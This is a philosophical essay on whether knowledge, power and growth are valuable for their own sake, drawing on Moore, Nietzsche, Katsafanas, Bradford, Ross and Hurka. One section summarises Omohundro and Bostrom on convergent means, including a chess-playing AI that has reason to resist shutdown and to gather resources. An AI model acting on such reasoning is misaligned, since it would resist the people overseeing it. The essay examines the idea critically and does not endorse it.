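# Knowledge, growth and power as ends in themselves in the long-run development of technology

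## What it means to value growth, power or knowledge for its own sake

Value theory, the study of what is good and why, has long distinguished things worth having for themselves from things worth having for what they lead to. Most defenders of technological progress value it for its results, such as curing diseases, feeding people and saving labour. A smaller group holds that knowledge, growth or power is worth having even apart from such results, and that a civilization should put it ahead of other aims.

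Consider a physician and an astronomer who both want technology to advance faster. The physician wants cures and, once people have those, comfort. The astronomer welcomes both but would want the advance without them, because she thinks a species ought to find out more and become able to do more each century. For a long time the two would act alike, because their aims require much the same computers, power stations and laboratories. They would disagree if medicine had dealt with every disease and nobody could name a comfort they lacked. The physician would then have no reason to pay for another laboratory, but the astronomer would still want the advances it could bring. They would also judge some risks differently. Suppose an experiment would settle a question about the early universe, but had no foreseeable practical use and a small chance of killing a great many people. The physician would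 see no benefit to weigh against the risk. The astronomer would count the knowledge itself as a benefit, though she might still vote against the experiment.

### Final and instrumental value

The astronomer gives the advance *final value*, the value a thing has for its own sake, while the physician gives it *instrumental value*, its value as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference with a chain of questions. If we ask the physician why faster computers are good, he answers that they shorten the search for drugs. If we ask why that is good, he answers that fewer people will be in pain. If we ask once more, he can only reply that it just is good. The chain ends with something whose goodness does not derive from the goodness of anything else. The astronomer's chain can end sooner, with the answer "we would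 understand more".

Many writers use "intrinsic value" to mean value as an end, but a thing can be valued as an end without being intrinsically good. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness* (first published in 1983), distinguishes whether a thing is good in itself or gets its goodness from another source (intrinsic or extrinsic) from whether it is good as an end or as a means (final or instrumental). In her best-known example, which Tucker discusses in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, a person may want a mink coat for its own sake, although its value depends on cold weather, an economy and a set of social symbols.

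Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, amends this scheme by separating how people value a thing from how the thing has value. Penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone valued it. A miser is foolish to value money for its own sake, because money is only a means. Likewise, the astronomer's devotion does not by itself show that the advance has final value.

### The isolation test

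In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) proposed testing whether a thing is good in itself by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. Things people cannot do without tend to look good in themselves even when they are not. Imagining them alone corrects this mistake because it removes everything they are needed for.

On a hypothetical planet, automated factories endlessly improve their own designs, and each generation of machines does more with less energy. Nobody lives there, and nobody will ever use, understand, enjoy or come across the machines. Most people would probably say that it isn't good that such a planet exists, and that it is no better in its ten-thousandth year than in its first. If they are right, improvement in technology has no value of its own, and whatever value it has on Earth comes from the people who use, understand or enjoy it.

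The case bears more directly on growth than on knowledge or power. Knowledge needs a knower, so the empty planet contains none. To test whether knowledge is valuable by itself, we have to add a mind that understands how the machines work but does nothing with that understanding, and people are likely to disagree about whether this has value. Moore himself concluded that knowledge has little or no value alone but adds greatly to the value of certain wholes, such as the enjoyment of a beautiful landscape that the viewer rightly believes to be real. Power also needs someone to have it, so the test case for power is a being that could achieve whatever it aimed at but never acts.

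That verdict on knowledge also shows a limit of the test. On Moore's view, the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, so a thing that fails the test may still be an essential part of something good. A defender of growth can say that people who strive, discover and hand on what they found make up such a whole, and that rising capability is part of it, not merely a cause of it. A more radical reply is that some final values are not intrinsic. *A Distinction in Value Intrinsic and For Its Own Sake* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) names Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill as philosophers who hold this view. If they are right, a thing can have final value because of its relations to other things, which the test removes. Philosophers who think that nothing is good unless it is good for someone object that nothing at all could be good on an empty planet,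 so the example shows nothing specific to machines.

### One value among several, the highest, or the only one

Even if the astronomer gets past these difficulties, she has shown only that the advance counts for something. The American philosopher William Frankena drew up a long list of things that people have thought good in themselves, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It includes knowledge and understanding, power and experiences of achievement, and adventure and novelty. It also includes pleasure, friendship, beauty, just distribution, peace and security, but it doesn't include growth.

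A person can accept every item on such a list without putting any of them first. Suppose a society can pay for a great telescope or for pain relief for its dying, but not both. If knowledge is one final value among several, it gives the society a reason to build the telescope, but other values may easily outweigh it. If knowledge ranks above the rest, the society should build the telescope, perhaps every time or, on a milder ranking, only when the gain in knowledge is large enough. If knowledge is the only final value, relieving pain matters only as far as it frees people to do research, and most dying people are too ill for that.

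The term *primary value* covers both the claim that a thing outranks other final values and the claim that it is the only one. Moore gave much of his book to theories on which only one kind of thing, usually pleasure, is good in itself, and he objected that their defenders had mistaken that thing for the meaning of "good". In practice, the two claims about primary value are easy to confuse. Without further argument, a good case that knowledge is worth having for itself does not support the demand that a civilization organise itself around knowledge.

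### Levels, rates and three kinds of stability

At any given time, a civilization has a certain amount of knowledge and a certain amount of power, meaning the capacity to bring about what it aims at. Growth is a change in a quantity like these, and a person can value the quantity for its own sake without valuing the change that way.

An invented example shows the difference between valuing capability and valuing its growth. Two civilizations each last a thousand years and raise their capability from 10 units to 100. The first climbs evenly during its opening century and then stays at 100, while the second climbs evenly over the whole thousand years. If what matters is capability added up over time, the first averages 55 units for one century and has 100 for the other nine, for a total of 955 unit-centuries. The second averages 55 for ten centuries, for a total of 550. But total growth is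 90 units in both, because the changes between time 0 and time *T* add up to *K*(*T*) − *K*(0), whatever happens in between, where *K*(*t*) is the level of capability at time *t*.

Someone who values growth for its own sake, and measures it by the total amount, has no reason to want it sooner. Someone who wants growth to be happening at every moment should prefer the civilization that grows slowly, and should regard the first civilization's nine centuries at the top as a failure. If gains count and losses do not, the best history would be one in which a civilization repeatedly collapses and rebuilds. Few admirers of growth want that. Many of them, I suspect most, value a high level of development and use the word "growth" for the process of reaching it.

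"Stability", the term used on the other side of the dispute, is also ambiguous. People use it for at least three aims: constant scale, keeping existing valuable things, and low risk of catastrophe. A society of constant size might pull down its old cities every generation. A society that preserved every building and custom might also keep a nuclear arsenal on alert, and one determined to avoid catastrophe might grow as fast as it could to pay for asteroid defences. An argument for one of these aims is therefore not an argument for the others, and each of them, like growth, can be an end or a means.

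### Convergent means

Some things are useful for almost any goal. The clearest accounts of this come from writing on artificial intelligence, though the reasoning applies to any agent that plans. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. The talk that went with the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess, and which values other things only as means to that goal. It has reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more games. It also has reason to improve its algorithms, because it would play better, and to collect space, time, free energy and matter, because they all help it play.

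The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) with two theses. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so one cannot assume that a very intelligent agent would care about science or anything else people associate with wisdom. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The *convergent means* he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. An agent that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather matter from distant stars, which it could use to build computers to work out the best use of the planet and defences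 to guard it. Even an agent whose whole goal was to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check its count again and again, as long as the extra effort did not set back anything it cared about.

Bostrom attaches qualifications that people who repeat the thesis often drop. Knowledge takes effort to acquire, and an agent with reliable advisers may need little of its own. In the standard formal model, a piece of information is worth the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus that of the best decision made without it. This value is never negative, but it is zero for information that will never affect a decision. Similarly, "better" technology is a convergent means only relative to somebody's aims and setting. Mechanised looms made more cloth for less effort, but the handloom weavers who fought them may have had good reasons, since the looms threatened to make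 their skills worthless. Even a world government with no rivals might hold back an invention that could help rebels or make the government's collapse more dangerous.

### The doubt this raises

Even with these qualifications, the main difficulty remains that people's esteem for knowledge, power and growing resources is poor evidence that these things have final value. They help with nearly everything people want, so people would come to prize them, teach their children to prize them and honour those who supply them whether or not they had any final value.

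The argument needs a psychological step, because usefulness alone does not make anyone value a thing for its own sake. As Bostrom remarks, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies, but nobody supposes that people have a drive to do it. Still, people sometimes turn a means into an end, as a miser does with money. John Stuart Mill thought this change could be legitimate and held that a means to happiness may become part of happiness, a claim that Moore called absurd.

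Kagan suggested that a thing can have final value because of its usefulness. His example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which may now be worth valuing for its own sake because of what it helped to bring about. An admirer of technology might say the same of the whole history of invention. Tucker objects that the pen's supposed final value would depend on its instrumental value, which in turn depends on the value of what it brought about. Because this dependence is transitive, the pen's value derives from the value of something else and is not final. He would call it sentimental value. One could loosen the definition so that a value counts as final if it derives only partly from other values, but Tucker answers that every knife would then qualify, since a knife's usefulness depends partly on its own shape. I find the objection hard to escape for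 inventions, so I think the astronomer needs an argument that does not start from what technology has done for people.

Something can be useful for almost any goal (a "convergent means") and also good in itself. Many people who value their own survival for its own sake would still do so after learning that survival is a convergent means. The doubt about whether people are mistaking a means for an end also applies to some opponents of growth, because a low risk of catastrophe is useful to anyone with plans. The British philosopher Nick Land claims that convergent means are the only real ends.

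Anyone justifying such a value therefore has to find a case where the thing is no longer useful but is still valuable. The clearest case is knowledge of a fact that will never alter any decision. Such knowledge has no instrumental value on the formula above, so someone who would still give something up to gain it, and can explain why this is more than a habit, has the start of an argument. The equivalent for power is a capacity that nobody will ever need, and for growth it is an increase that no longer serves anyone. The person making the argument must also specify whether the level of the thing is good or the change in that level. If the argument is meant to support putting the thing first, they must specify what it outranks and how much of those other goods may be sacrificed for it, such as how much comfort, safety or relief from pain the astronomer may give up for a telescope whose discoveries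 nobody will ever use.

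## Power: Nietzsche and the argument that all action aims at overcoming resistance

Someone who values power for its own sake has to explain why a capacity would be worth having once nobody needs it. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) went further and judged everything else by power. In *The Antichrist*, a polemic against Christianity written in 1888, he defines the good as whatever raises the feeling of power, the will to power and power itself in human beings, and the bad as whatever comes from weakness. He defines happiness as the feeling "that power increases—that resistance is overcome". Happiness is then part of gaining power rather than a result of having it, as most people who want power expect it to be, so someone who has stopped gaining power may be contented but isn't happy.

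### Nietzsche's standard and its sources

*Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) bases the standard on a claim about life. Nietzsche allows that people of similar strength within one group may do well not to injure one another. But he thinks a society that made this its basic principle would decay, because life is essentially a matter of taking over what is foreign and weaker. This resembles arguments from natural selection, except that Nietzsche treated survival as a side effect of striving for power. *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) applies the standard to whole societies and their institutions, as well as to individual characters. Nietzsche writes that a legal order meant to end all struggle would be hostile to life, and that one can measure progress by how much people had to sacrifice for it.

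Even if all living things strive for power, it does not follow that power is good. Nietzsche has more difficulty showing that it is because he denies that there are objective values and holds that people create the values they live by. Silk (2013), in a review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, explains that readers have long wondered how power could then have a privileged place among values.

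Nietzsche's most sweeping statements come from *The Will to Power*, a book he never finished. According to the translator's preface in Project Gutenberg's edition, the people who published it after his death arranged it themselves from little more than a large collection of notes and rough drafts. In one note, Nietzsche claims that the world is will to power and nothing besides. In another, he writes that people want an increase in power rather than pleasure, and therefore need something to oppose them. Such notes show that he tried an idea out, but not that he would have stood by it. Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, doubts that Nietzsche thought every action aims at power. He thinks Nietzsche saw power as one of several values that Christian morality had wrongly denigrated.

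### Reginster's reading

Bernard Reginster's *The Affirmation of Life* (2006) interprets Nietzsche's term "power" more narrowly than usual, so that to will power is to will the activity of overcoming resistance. A climber has power in this sense if she wants to reach a summit, meets resistance on the way, and overcomes it. She would not have it if she took a cable car, which would remove the resistance, or if she failed to reach the top. She has to want the summit or some other specific end, because nobody can overcome resistance in general.

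A person with this kind of will can never be finished. The climber tries to reach the top, but when she gets there the activity she valued is over and she needs another mountain. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, whom Nietzsche read closely, thought this restlessness condemned people to swing between unsatisfied desire and boredom. Reginster reads Nietzsche as accepting the restlessness but rejecting Schopenhauer's pessimism about it. If overcoming resistance is good, then so is having more of it to overcome. Reginster concludes that people should want suffering to continue, where "suffering" means the effect of resistance to their will, because otherwise they would have nothing left to overcome.

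A simple model shows how this can become a demand for endless growth. Suppose a climb offers the climber real resistance only if it is 20 per cent harder than anything she can already do, and each success raises her ability to the level of that climb. If her ability starts at *A*, it will be *A* × 1.2^*n* after *n* successes. After ten successes she needs climbs more than six times as hard as the hardest she could do at the start, and she can never stop seeking harder ones.

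The model assumes, however, that each success makes a person more skilled. A chess player could spend forty years playing opponents exactly as strong as himself, win half the games and overcome fresh resistance every week without improving. Reginster's reading therefore implies endless activity for everyone, but endless growth only for those who keep learning, unless overcoming more resistance is always better than overcoming less. This growth is in the difficulty of the tasks and the skill of the person, and it can happen without a rise in output or energy use.

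Resistance is not a convergent means, because it doesn't help with most goals. An agent that only wanted to win at chess would choose the weakest opponent it could find. People who seek resistance are therefore less likely to be mistaking a means for an end than people who seek wealth or capability. Some doubt remains, because people who enjoy hard work get more done, which gives parents and employers their own reasons to praise effort.

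### Katsafanas's argument

Paul Katsafanas tries to close the gap between what people strive for and what is good. He first published his argument in *Deriving ethics from action* (2011) and developed it in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013). His approach, *constitutivism*, derives reasons from what it is to act. Chess is the usual illustration. Someone who moves the pieces without trying to achieve checkmate isn't really playing, and anyone who is playing has a reason to make moves that lead to checkmate. People cannot give up acting the way they can give up chess, so if action itself has an aim, everyone has the reasons that come with it.

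Robertson (2017), in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism*, sets out the steps in detail. In outline, they are:

1. An aim sets a standard of success. Anyone who aims at something has some reason to achieve it, although other reasons may outweigh this one.
2. An aim is *constitutive* of an activity if every instance of the activity has that aim, and having it is part of what makes it an instance of that activity.
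3. Drives move people to act, and a drive seeks its own expression more than any particular result. A painter's creative drive does not end with a finished canvas but soon moves her to start another.
4. Drives express themselves by meeting and overcoming resistance. Since all actions come from drives, all actions aim at overcoming resistance, and this aim is constitutive of action.
5. Action has another constitutive aim, which Katsafanas calls *agential activity*. Agents aim to approve of what they do, in a way that would survive their learning what moved them to do it. Because the will to power is part of what moves them every time, acting commits them to approving of it.
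6. Agents therefore have reason to seek resistance and overcome it. In the long run they have more reason to choose projects that involve more of it, and they should give up values that conflict with the will to power.

This would solve Silk's puzzle about Nietzsche. Everyone who acts would be committed to valuing power, even though power would not be valuable independently of human beings.

Katsafanas claims that people seek only the resistance that belongs to what they are doing, so his view doesn't give them a reason to cut off their own limbs. Even so, the psychology is hard to believe. Huddleston describes an ordinary morning on which he reaches for his glasses and makes coffee. He leaves the glasses by the bed so that he won't have to hunt for them, and he does not hope that the coffee machine will be broken. He does want resistance on a rowing machine, and he turns a crank to increase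 it. He also points out that every action uses some energy, but using energy isn't what actions aim at.

Katsafanas argues that even a man lying on the couch watching a bad sitcom meets resistance, because he has to follow the programme, hold himself up and ignore his other desires. Where this answer fails, Katsafanas can say that a small action is part of a larger one that does aim at resistance, as moving a pen is part of writing a difficult paper. Silk objects that every action is part of the larger action of living one's life, so by this reasoning almost any aim a person has at some point would count as an aim of everything they do. Leffler (2016), in *The Foundations of Agency*, disputes both the account of agential activity and the psychology of drives. These objections don't rule out a narrower claim, which Huddleston accepts, that with some goals people want the resistance as well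 as the goal.

### The shmagency objection

David Enoch, in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), argued that constitutivism would fail even if action did have an aim of its own. He imagined a *shmagent*, who behaves much as agents do but lacks the aim that supposedly makes behaviour action. If a philosopher tells him that he isn't really acting, the shmagent can answer that he doesn't mind. Robertson gives the example of Ann, who moves her knight diagonally. When Bob objects that this isn't chess, she agrees, says they can call it "schmess", and goes on playing.

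Katsafanas replies that nobody can leave action the way Ann can leave chess. Deciding to be a shmagent would itself be an action, and would therefore have the aim the shmagent claims to lack. Robertson is not sure this works, because a decision could have the aim while the behaviour that follows from it does not. A person who drifts along with the herd, never trying to determine what she does, may not be acting in Katsafanas's full sense.

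Enoch's other objection is more serious. He says that "you inescapably do this" supports "you should do this" no better than "you actually do this" does. Katsafanas answers that having any aim gives a person a reason to pursue it, and that inescapability only explains why everyone has this one. Huddleston tests this answer by imagining that some powerful economists spray a potion into the air, after which people cannot help trying to satisfy as many of their own preferences as possible in everything they do. Their aim has changed, but it would be odd to conclude that what they have most reason to do has changed with it. If Katsafanas replies that satisfying preferences is not the true aim of action, he seems to have decided beforehand which aims are worth having.

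Katsafanas's reply works against someone who says he is opting out of action. It doesn't help with the potion, because being unable to stop pursuing something does not make it worth pursuing. A man who compulsively counts the stairs aims to count them, but that gives him at most a very weak reason to do so.

### Why overcome more?

If the argument succeeds up to this point, everyone has some reason to overcome some resistance, and the man on the couch is already doing so. To support a demand for growth, the argument must also show that overcoming more resistance is better. Katsafanas criticises other constitutivists for having no answer to the question "why bother?", so he needs to answer it himself.

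One of the two reasons he gives is that a person who approves of an aim cannot justifiably decline to pursue it as far as possible. But Silk observes that people often sensibly limit how far they pursue an aim, as when they want to make money but not as much as they can.

The other answer is that reasons for philosophy add up over a lifetime. Resting may be better than more philosophy on a given evening, but the will to power supplies a reason for philosophy every evening, while reasons for resting come and go. Robertson replies that someone whose project is to loaf has a reason to loaf every evening too. Adding up reasons this way also works only if they all weigh the same, which would mean that helping a person in desperate need counts for no more than helping someone out of a minor difficulty. So the part of the theory that would support endless growth has the weakest argument behind it.

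### Bradford on difficulty

The American philosopher Gwen Bradford defends the value of difficulty without claiming that everyone aims at it. In *Achievement* (2015), she analyses an achievement as a difficult process that leads to a product, which the person brings about competently and not by luck. How difficult a task is depends on how much effort it takes, so the same climb may be an achievement for a beginner but not for a guide. She explains why effort is good by appealing to perfectionism, the view that a good life develops the capacities central to human nature. She counts the will and reason among these capacities. Difficult tasks exercise both, so an achievement can have value even if its product is worthless.

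On this view, difficulty has final value but is not the primary value. Huddleston compares eating as many hot chicken wings as possible in a short time with spending that time talking to an old friend. The conversation is better, even though eating the wings involves more resistance. Only someone who ranks difficulty above everything else has to conclude that eating the wings is the better choice.

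Difficulty is also easy to add. A mathematician could make her work harder by giving up paper. If effort is good in itself, each proof would then contain a little more of something good, but she would presumably prove fewer theorems, and most people would think that a bad trade.

### From a person to a civilization

All of this concerns individual agents, so it isn't enough to support a claim about how a civilization should develop. A civilization need not aim at overcoming resistance even if all its members do, just as a chess tournament doesn't aim at checkmate even though every player does.

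Katsafanas derives his conclusion from drives, which no single success satisfies, and from the approval people give to their own motives, so showing that organisations act is not enough to extend it to them. A space agency has goals, represents them in its plans and works towards them, so it meets the minimal account of action that Huddleston prefers, although he regards corporate agents as a borderline case. But it has procedures and budgets rather than drives, and it could reach its goal and close.

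A society's progress can also differ from that of its members. Calculus is hard for almost every student, although mathematicians worked it out centuries ago. In a civilization that discovered nothing new for ten thousand years, people could still learn the violin, train for races and bring up children, and each could face as much resistance as they could manage. Another civilization might advance rapidly because of a few specialists and their equipment, while everyone else had nothing difficult to do. If the good lies in individuals overcoming resistance, the first civilization does better.

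A defender could answer that some resistance exists only at the frontier, because nobody can be the first to prove a theorem that someone else has proved. That is true, and it is a reason to keep a frontier open, but it applies mainly to the few people who work there and also counts against finishing the work quickly.

### A proof by hand and a proof by machine

Suppose a mathematician spends three years finding a proof of a theorem. A colleague asks a machine to prove the same theorem and receives the same proof in an afternoon. Both of them understand why the theorem is true.

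Whether the machine has given the colleague more power depends on which of Huddleston's three conceptions of power we use. If power is overcoming resistance, the first mathematician exercised it for three years, and her colleague exercised it only in following a long argument. If power is having capacities that help people achieve their goals, the colleague has gained some, at least while he has the machine, because he can now settle questions that would once have taken him years. The third conception, which Huddleston calls dominance, is the justified feeling of having achieved one's goal. The colleague can have that feeling if he wanted the theorem settled, but not if he wanted to prove it himself. On Bradford's account, understanding the proof would be an achievement of the colleague's if it was hard enough for him, but finding it would not.

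The colleague might, however, go on to use the theorem as a step towards a problem that takes three years even with the machine's help. He will then have struggled as much as the first mathematician and got further. Technology has removed one kind of resistance and brought him to another, as better boots and ropes do for climbers. But if the machine also solves the next problem in an afternoon, and the one after that, he can only read its solutions. On Reginster's interpretation of Nietzsche, therefore, a labour-saving technology is good for its users only as long as harder tasks remain to which they can still contribute.

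Huddleston borrows an extreme case from the philosopher Ken Gemes: a being who instantly gets whatever it wishes for. Most people would call this being all-powerful, but if power is the overcoming of resistance, the being has none, because nothing ever resists it. A civilization that came close to this condition would have almost unlimited power in the ordinary sense, but would lose what Nietzsche, on Reginster's reading, values.

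People in such a civilization could create resistance for themselves. Rowing machines are technology built to provide it, squash players choose opponents of about their own strength, and a mathematician could decline to look at a computer's proof of a theorem. The definition of power as overcoming resistance allows this, since proving the theorem unaided is also an end, and a hard one. But an old theorem would serve that purpose as well as a new one, so choosing obstacles preserves the value of struggle by separating it from technological progress.

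### Domination and self-overcoming

Nietzsche's texts give grounds for the charge that his standard permits the strong to do as they like. In the passage of *The Antichrist* that defines happiness, he also writes that the weak shall perish and that one should help them to do so. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, he claims that life is essentially conquest.

Defenders reply that the highest form of power is power over oneself. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), Life tells Zarathustra that it must always overcome itself. The *Genealogy* describes how the drive that once made conquerors turned inward when people had to live together in peace, and became the force with which they discipline and reshape themselves. In an unpublished note, Nietzsche writes that the wish to rule has often seemed to him a sign of inner weakness. Reginster's definition fits these passages well. Crushing a helpless victim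 shows very little power because the victim offers hardly any resistance, whereas a bad habit or an unsolved problem can resist for decades.

These replies show that the view does not require domination, but not that it forbids it, since victims who fight back also provide resistance to overcome. Robertson imagines Fred, a serial killer who approves of his own values and has to overcome great obstacles for years to avoid being caught. On Katsafanas's theory, Fred seems to have strong reasons to continue. Replying that he is likely to go to prison is a poor answer, because it makes the case against murder depend on law enforcement, and because prison would also give him plenty of resistance to overcome.

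Katsafanas says that Nietzsche does not condone vicious action as such, and that power gives people only some reasons, which their other values can outweigh. Fred, however, has no other values that could outweigh these reasons. Huddleston adds that the theory does not explain the force of the outweighing reasons, although they matter most. The theory also has a problem for people who do have such values, because it requires them to test their values against the will to power and drop those that conflict with it. Katsafanas thinks that some of the values Nietzsche opposed, which include compassion, equality and peacefulness, would fail this test.

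The same difficulty arises between societies. A people determined to stay independent offers more resistance than an uninhabited desert, so an expanding civilization that cared only about overcoming resistance would have a reason to prefer conquering the people to settling the desert. To rule that out, it would need another value that outranks power, at least when the resistance comes from other people.

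## Knowledge: Ross, Hurka and the claim that understanding is good in itself

A civilization that prized understanding would have less reason to conquer its neighbours than one that prized resistance, because one person can learn a theorem without anyone else losing it. The idea that knowledge is good in itself is also much older than Nietzsche's standard. The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka (2024) traces it from Plato and Aristotle through Aquinas, Spinoza and Hegel in the first of three Oxford lectures on knowledge and achievement. The modern discussion draws heavily on a short argument by the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971).

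### Ross's two worlds

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross asks readers to compare two states of the universe. Both contain the same amount of virtue and pleasure, and the virtuous get the same share of the pleasure. But people in the first understand the nature and laws of the universe far better than people in the second. Ross thinks nobody can doubt that the first is better.

This test is less demanding than Moore's isolation test, because Ross considers knowledge as part of ordinary people's lives and asks whether more of it would improve the whole. Someone who thinks knowledge is valuable only in combination with other goods can therefore agree with Ross about the two worlds.

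A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, has to say that the two worlds are equally good. The hedonist can reply that many readers disagree because Ross's stipulation of equal pleasure is hard to obey. People who understand nature can usually cure more diseases and predict more floods, and they often enjoy their curiosity, so a reader who accepts the stipulation may still half expect the world with more knowledge to contain more pleasure later. Henry Sidgwick gave a general version of this reply in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), arguing that common sense praises knowledge and similar goods roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce.

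The stipulation is easier to obey if we suppose that both worlds will end tonight and that the extra understanding concerns galaxies nobody could ever reach. Some people will still prefer the world with more understanding. The hedonist can attribute that preference to habit, but something people value out of habit may still be valuable, so at this point neither side has refuted the other.

Hurka also draws support from Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, an imaginary device that gives its user the inner feelings of any activity she chooses. He thinks that if life on the machine isn't ideal, this is largely because the user has false beliefs about her place in the world and never achieves what she thinks she is achieving. The example counts against hedonism, since the machine can supply as much pleasure as anyone likes. It is weaker evidence for the value of science, because a person might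 refuse to be deceived about her own marriage and yet not care how stars form.

*The Intrinsic Value of Scientific Knowledge and Understanding* argues that true beliefs are intrinsically valuable because people value them for their own sake, and because this valuing helps to explain the scientific worldview as a whole. But misers also value money for its own sake, so the argument needs to explain why a scientist's valuing of truth is evidence of intrinsic value when a miser's valuing of money is not.

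### Knowledge as an exercise of reason

Ross appeals to a judgement about cases and doesn't explain why understanding is good. Hurka offers an explanation in *Perfectionism* (1993). On his view, a good life develops certain capacities, including reason, and knowing things exercises reason. He counts knowledge as one of several objective human goods, alongside achievement and deep personal relations.

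In his recent lectures, Hurka says that other animals think about their immediate surroundings, but people can grasp facts about the distant past or a faraway star, and can see how one fact explains another. He argues that if human lives can have value that animal lives lack, something that people have and animals lack must account for it, though he doesn't claim that a capacity is good merely because only humans have it. A hedonist could answer that the difference is people's wider range of pleasures.

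This explanation affects what Hurka counts as knowledge. He holds that a person knows something if she has a justified true belief and the facts that make it true help explain why she is justified. She is justified if she believes it because of her evidence, since basing beliefs on evidence is how she uses reason. Some philosophers require only that a belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Hurka objects that thermometers are also reliable, yet their reliability hardly makes the world better.

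### Counting grains of sand

When Hurka applied for a job at Harvard, an interviewer asked him whether it is intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. If knowledge is good in itself, it seems that this must be good too, and that someone who spent his life counting sand would have spent it well.

One could reply that knowledge has value only above some threshold of significance. In the second of his 2024 lectures, Hurka rejects this because many truths just below the threshold would then be worth less than one truth just above it. He accepts that the sand count has some value, but so little that a person could almost always do something better than collect it.

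He then needs a measure of significance, and he develops one from Ross's remark that knowledge of general principles is worth more than knowledge of isolated facts. Hurka thinks Ross ran two kinds of generality together:

- *Intrinsic generality* depends on how much of the world a truth is about. Laws of motion that hold everywhere have more of it than laws about bodies falling on Earth. Its value must level off, or knowing a single law of physics would be worth incredibly more than knowing any particular fact.
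- *Relative generality* depends on how many other truths a person has actually used this one to explain.

People can explain a great deal about a tiny subject. Hurka once walked past a pond north of Toronto that biologists were studying, and supposed that they knew how changes in the water's temperature affected each species in it.

To illustrate relative generality, Hurka gives each known truth one unit of value for itself and one more for every other truth it helps the person explain, directly or through intermediate steps. The total value of seven known truths can therefore vary greatly, depending on how many of the others each one helps explain.

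| How the seven truths are related | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Seven isolated facts | 7 × 1 | 7 |
| One law that explains six facts | 6 × 1 + 7 | 13 |
| One law that explains two narrower laws, each of which explains two facts | 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 | 17 |

Hurka attaches no importance to the particular numbers, and taken literally they would not solve the problem of the sand counter. A law that explains *n* facts brings the total to 2*n* + 1, while *n* + 1 isolated facts are worth *n* + 1, so adding a single layer of explanation never quite doubles the value. Fourteen unrelated facts would be worth 14 units, more than the 13 for the law and its six facts. Someone who counted the grains on a thousand beaches would have a thousand units, far more than most physicists.

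Another part of Hurka's account stops him. It sorts truths into kinds and gives further truths of the same kind little or no extra value. If each new beach is worth half as much as the one before, all thousand together are worth less than twice the first. Hurka also values a law more if it explains different kinds of fact, as Newton's law of gravitation does for both falling bodies and the motion of the planets.

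That answers the objection, but Hurka says the division into kinds comes from a judgement that it is better to know a greater variety of truths, not from nature. The measure therefore makes the preference for physics over sand more precise without giving a sceptic an independent reason to share it. The simple arithmetic also gives odd results. If seven truths form a single chain, each explaining the next, they are worth 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 units, far more than one elegant law that explains six things at once. Hurka leaves open how his measure should account for simplicity.

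Treanor (2020), in *Perspectivalism About Knowledge and Error*, rejects the premise behind the problem, arguing that truths seem to differ in value only because of a mistaken picture of how to measure knowledge. If someone can know more by knowing one truth than by knowing another, a physicist may simply know more than the sand counter, even if the counter could list more truths.

### Having knowledge or seeking it

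The German dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote in 1778 that if God offered him a choice between all truth and a constant search for it in which he was certain always to err, he would choose the search. Ross's comparison of worlds doesn't bear on this choice, because the worlds differ in what people understand, not in how they came to understand it.

Hurka thinks research can involve three goods at once: the knowledge it produces, the virtue of wanting knowledge for its own sake, and the achievement of reaching it by difficult steps, as when physicists confirmed that the Higgs boson exists. Unlike Bradford, he measures difficulty by the complexity of the task rather than the effort it takes. He also gives some value to justified beliefs that turn out to be false. Suppose the top law in the three-tier arrangement is false, though the evidence justified believing it and believing that it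 explained the rest. If justified false beliefs have half the value of knowledge, the top law is worth 3.5 units instead of 7, and the total falls only from 17 to 13.5.

If machines make the discoveries, people can have some of these goods without the others. Suppose a machine answers seven questions correctly, and people have good evidence that they can rely on it. They then know seven isolated facts, worth 7 units in Hurka's model. If the machine also shows them how one answer explains the other six, and they follow the explanation, the total rises to 13. Somebody who values having knowledge should therefore care less about who finds the truth than about whether anyone understands it. If nobody reads the answers, any value depends on whether the machine itself knows something. On Hurka's account, that would depend on whether it believes things because of evidence or merely registers them,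 as a thermometer does.

People lose the achievement of discovery. Someone who agrees with Lessing would see the machine much as a keen walker sees a ride to the end of the trail, and might want to leave some questions unanswered so that people could work on them, though it would be strange to do this for the sake of knowledge.

### When the main truths are known

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a civilization whose technology is fully mature and whose machines do all necessary work, including research, better than people can. Its members need not feel bored, since they could alter their own feelings. But Bostrom separately asks whether their lives would really be interesting. If that depends on discovering fundamental truths, they may run out, because a civilization can discover each one only once. Later researchers would have smaller and smaller details to fill in.

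Hurka's model shows how steep the decline could be. One more fact under a narrower law in the three-tier arrangement adds 3 units, one for the fact and one for each of the two laws that explain it. A new law that explained all seven truths would add 8. In a body of a million truths, a new law that explained everything would add 1,000,001 units, while another fact two levels below the top would still add only 3. Truths will never run out, since arithmetic alone has infinitely many, but most are no more interesting than the sand counts.

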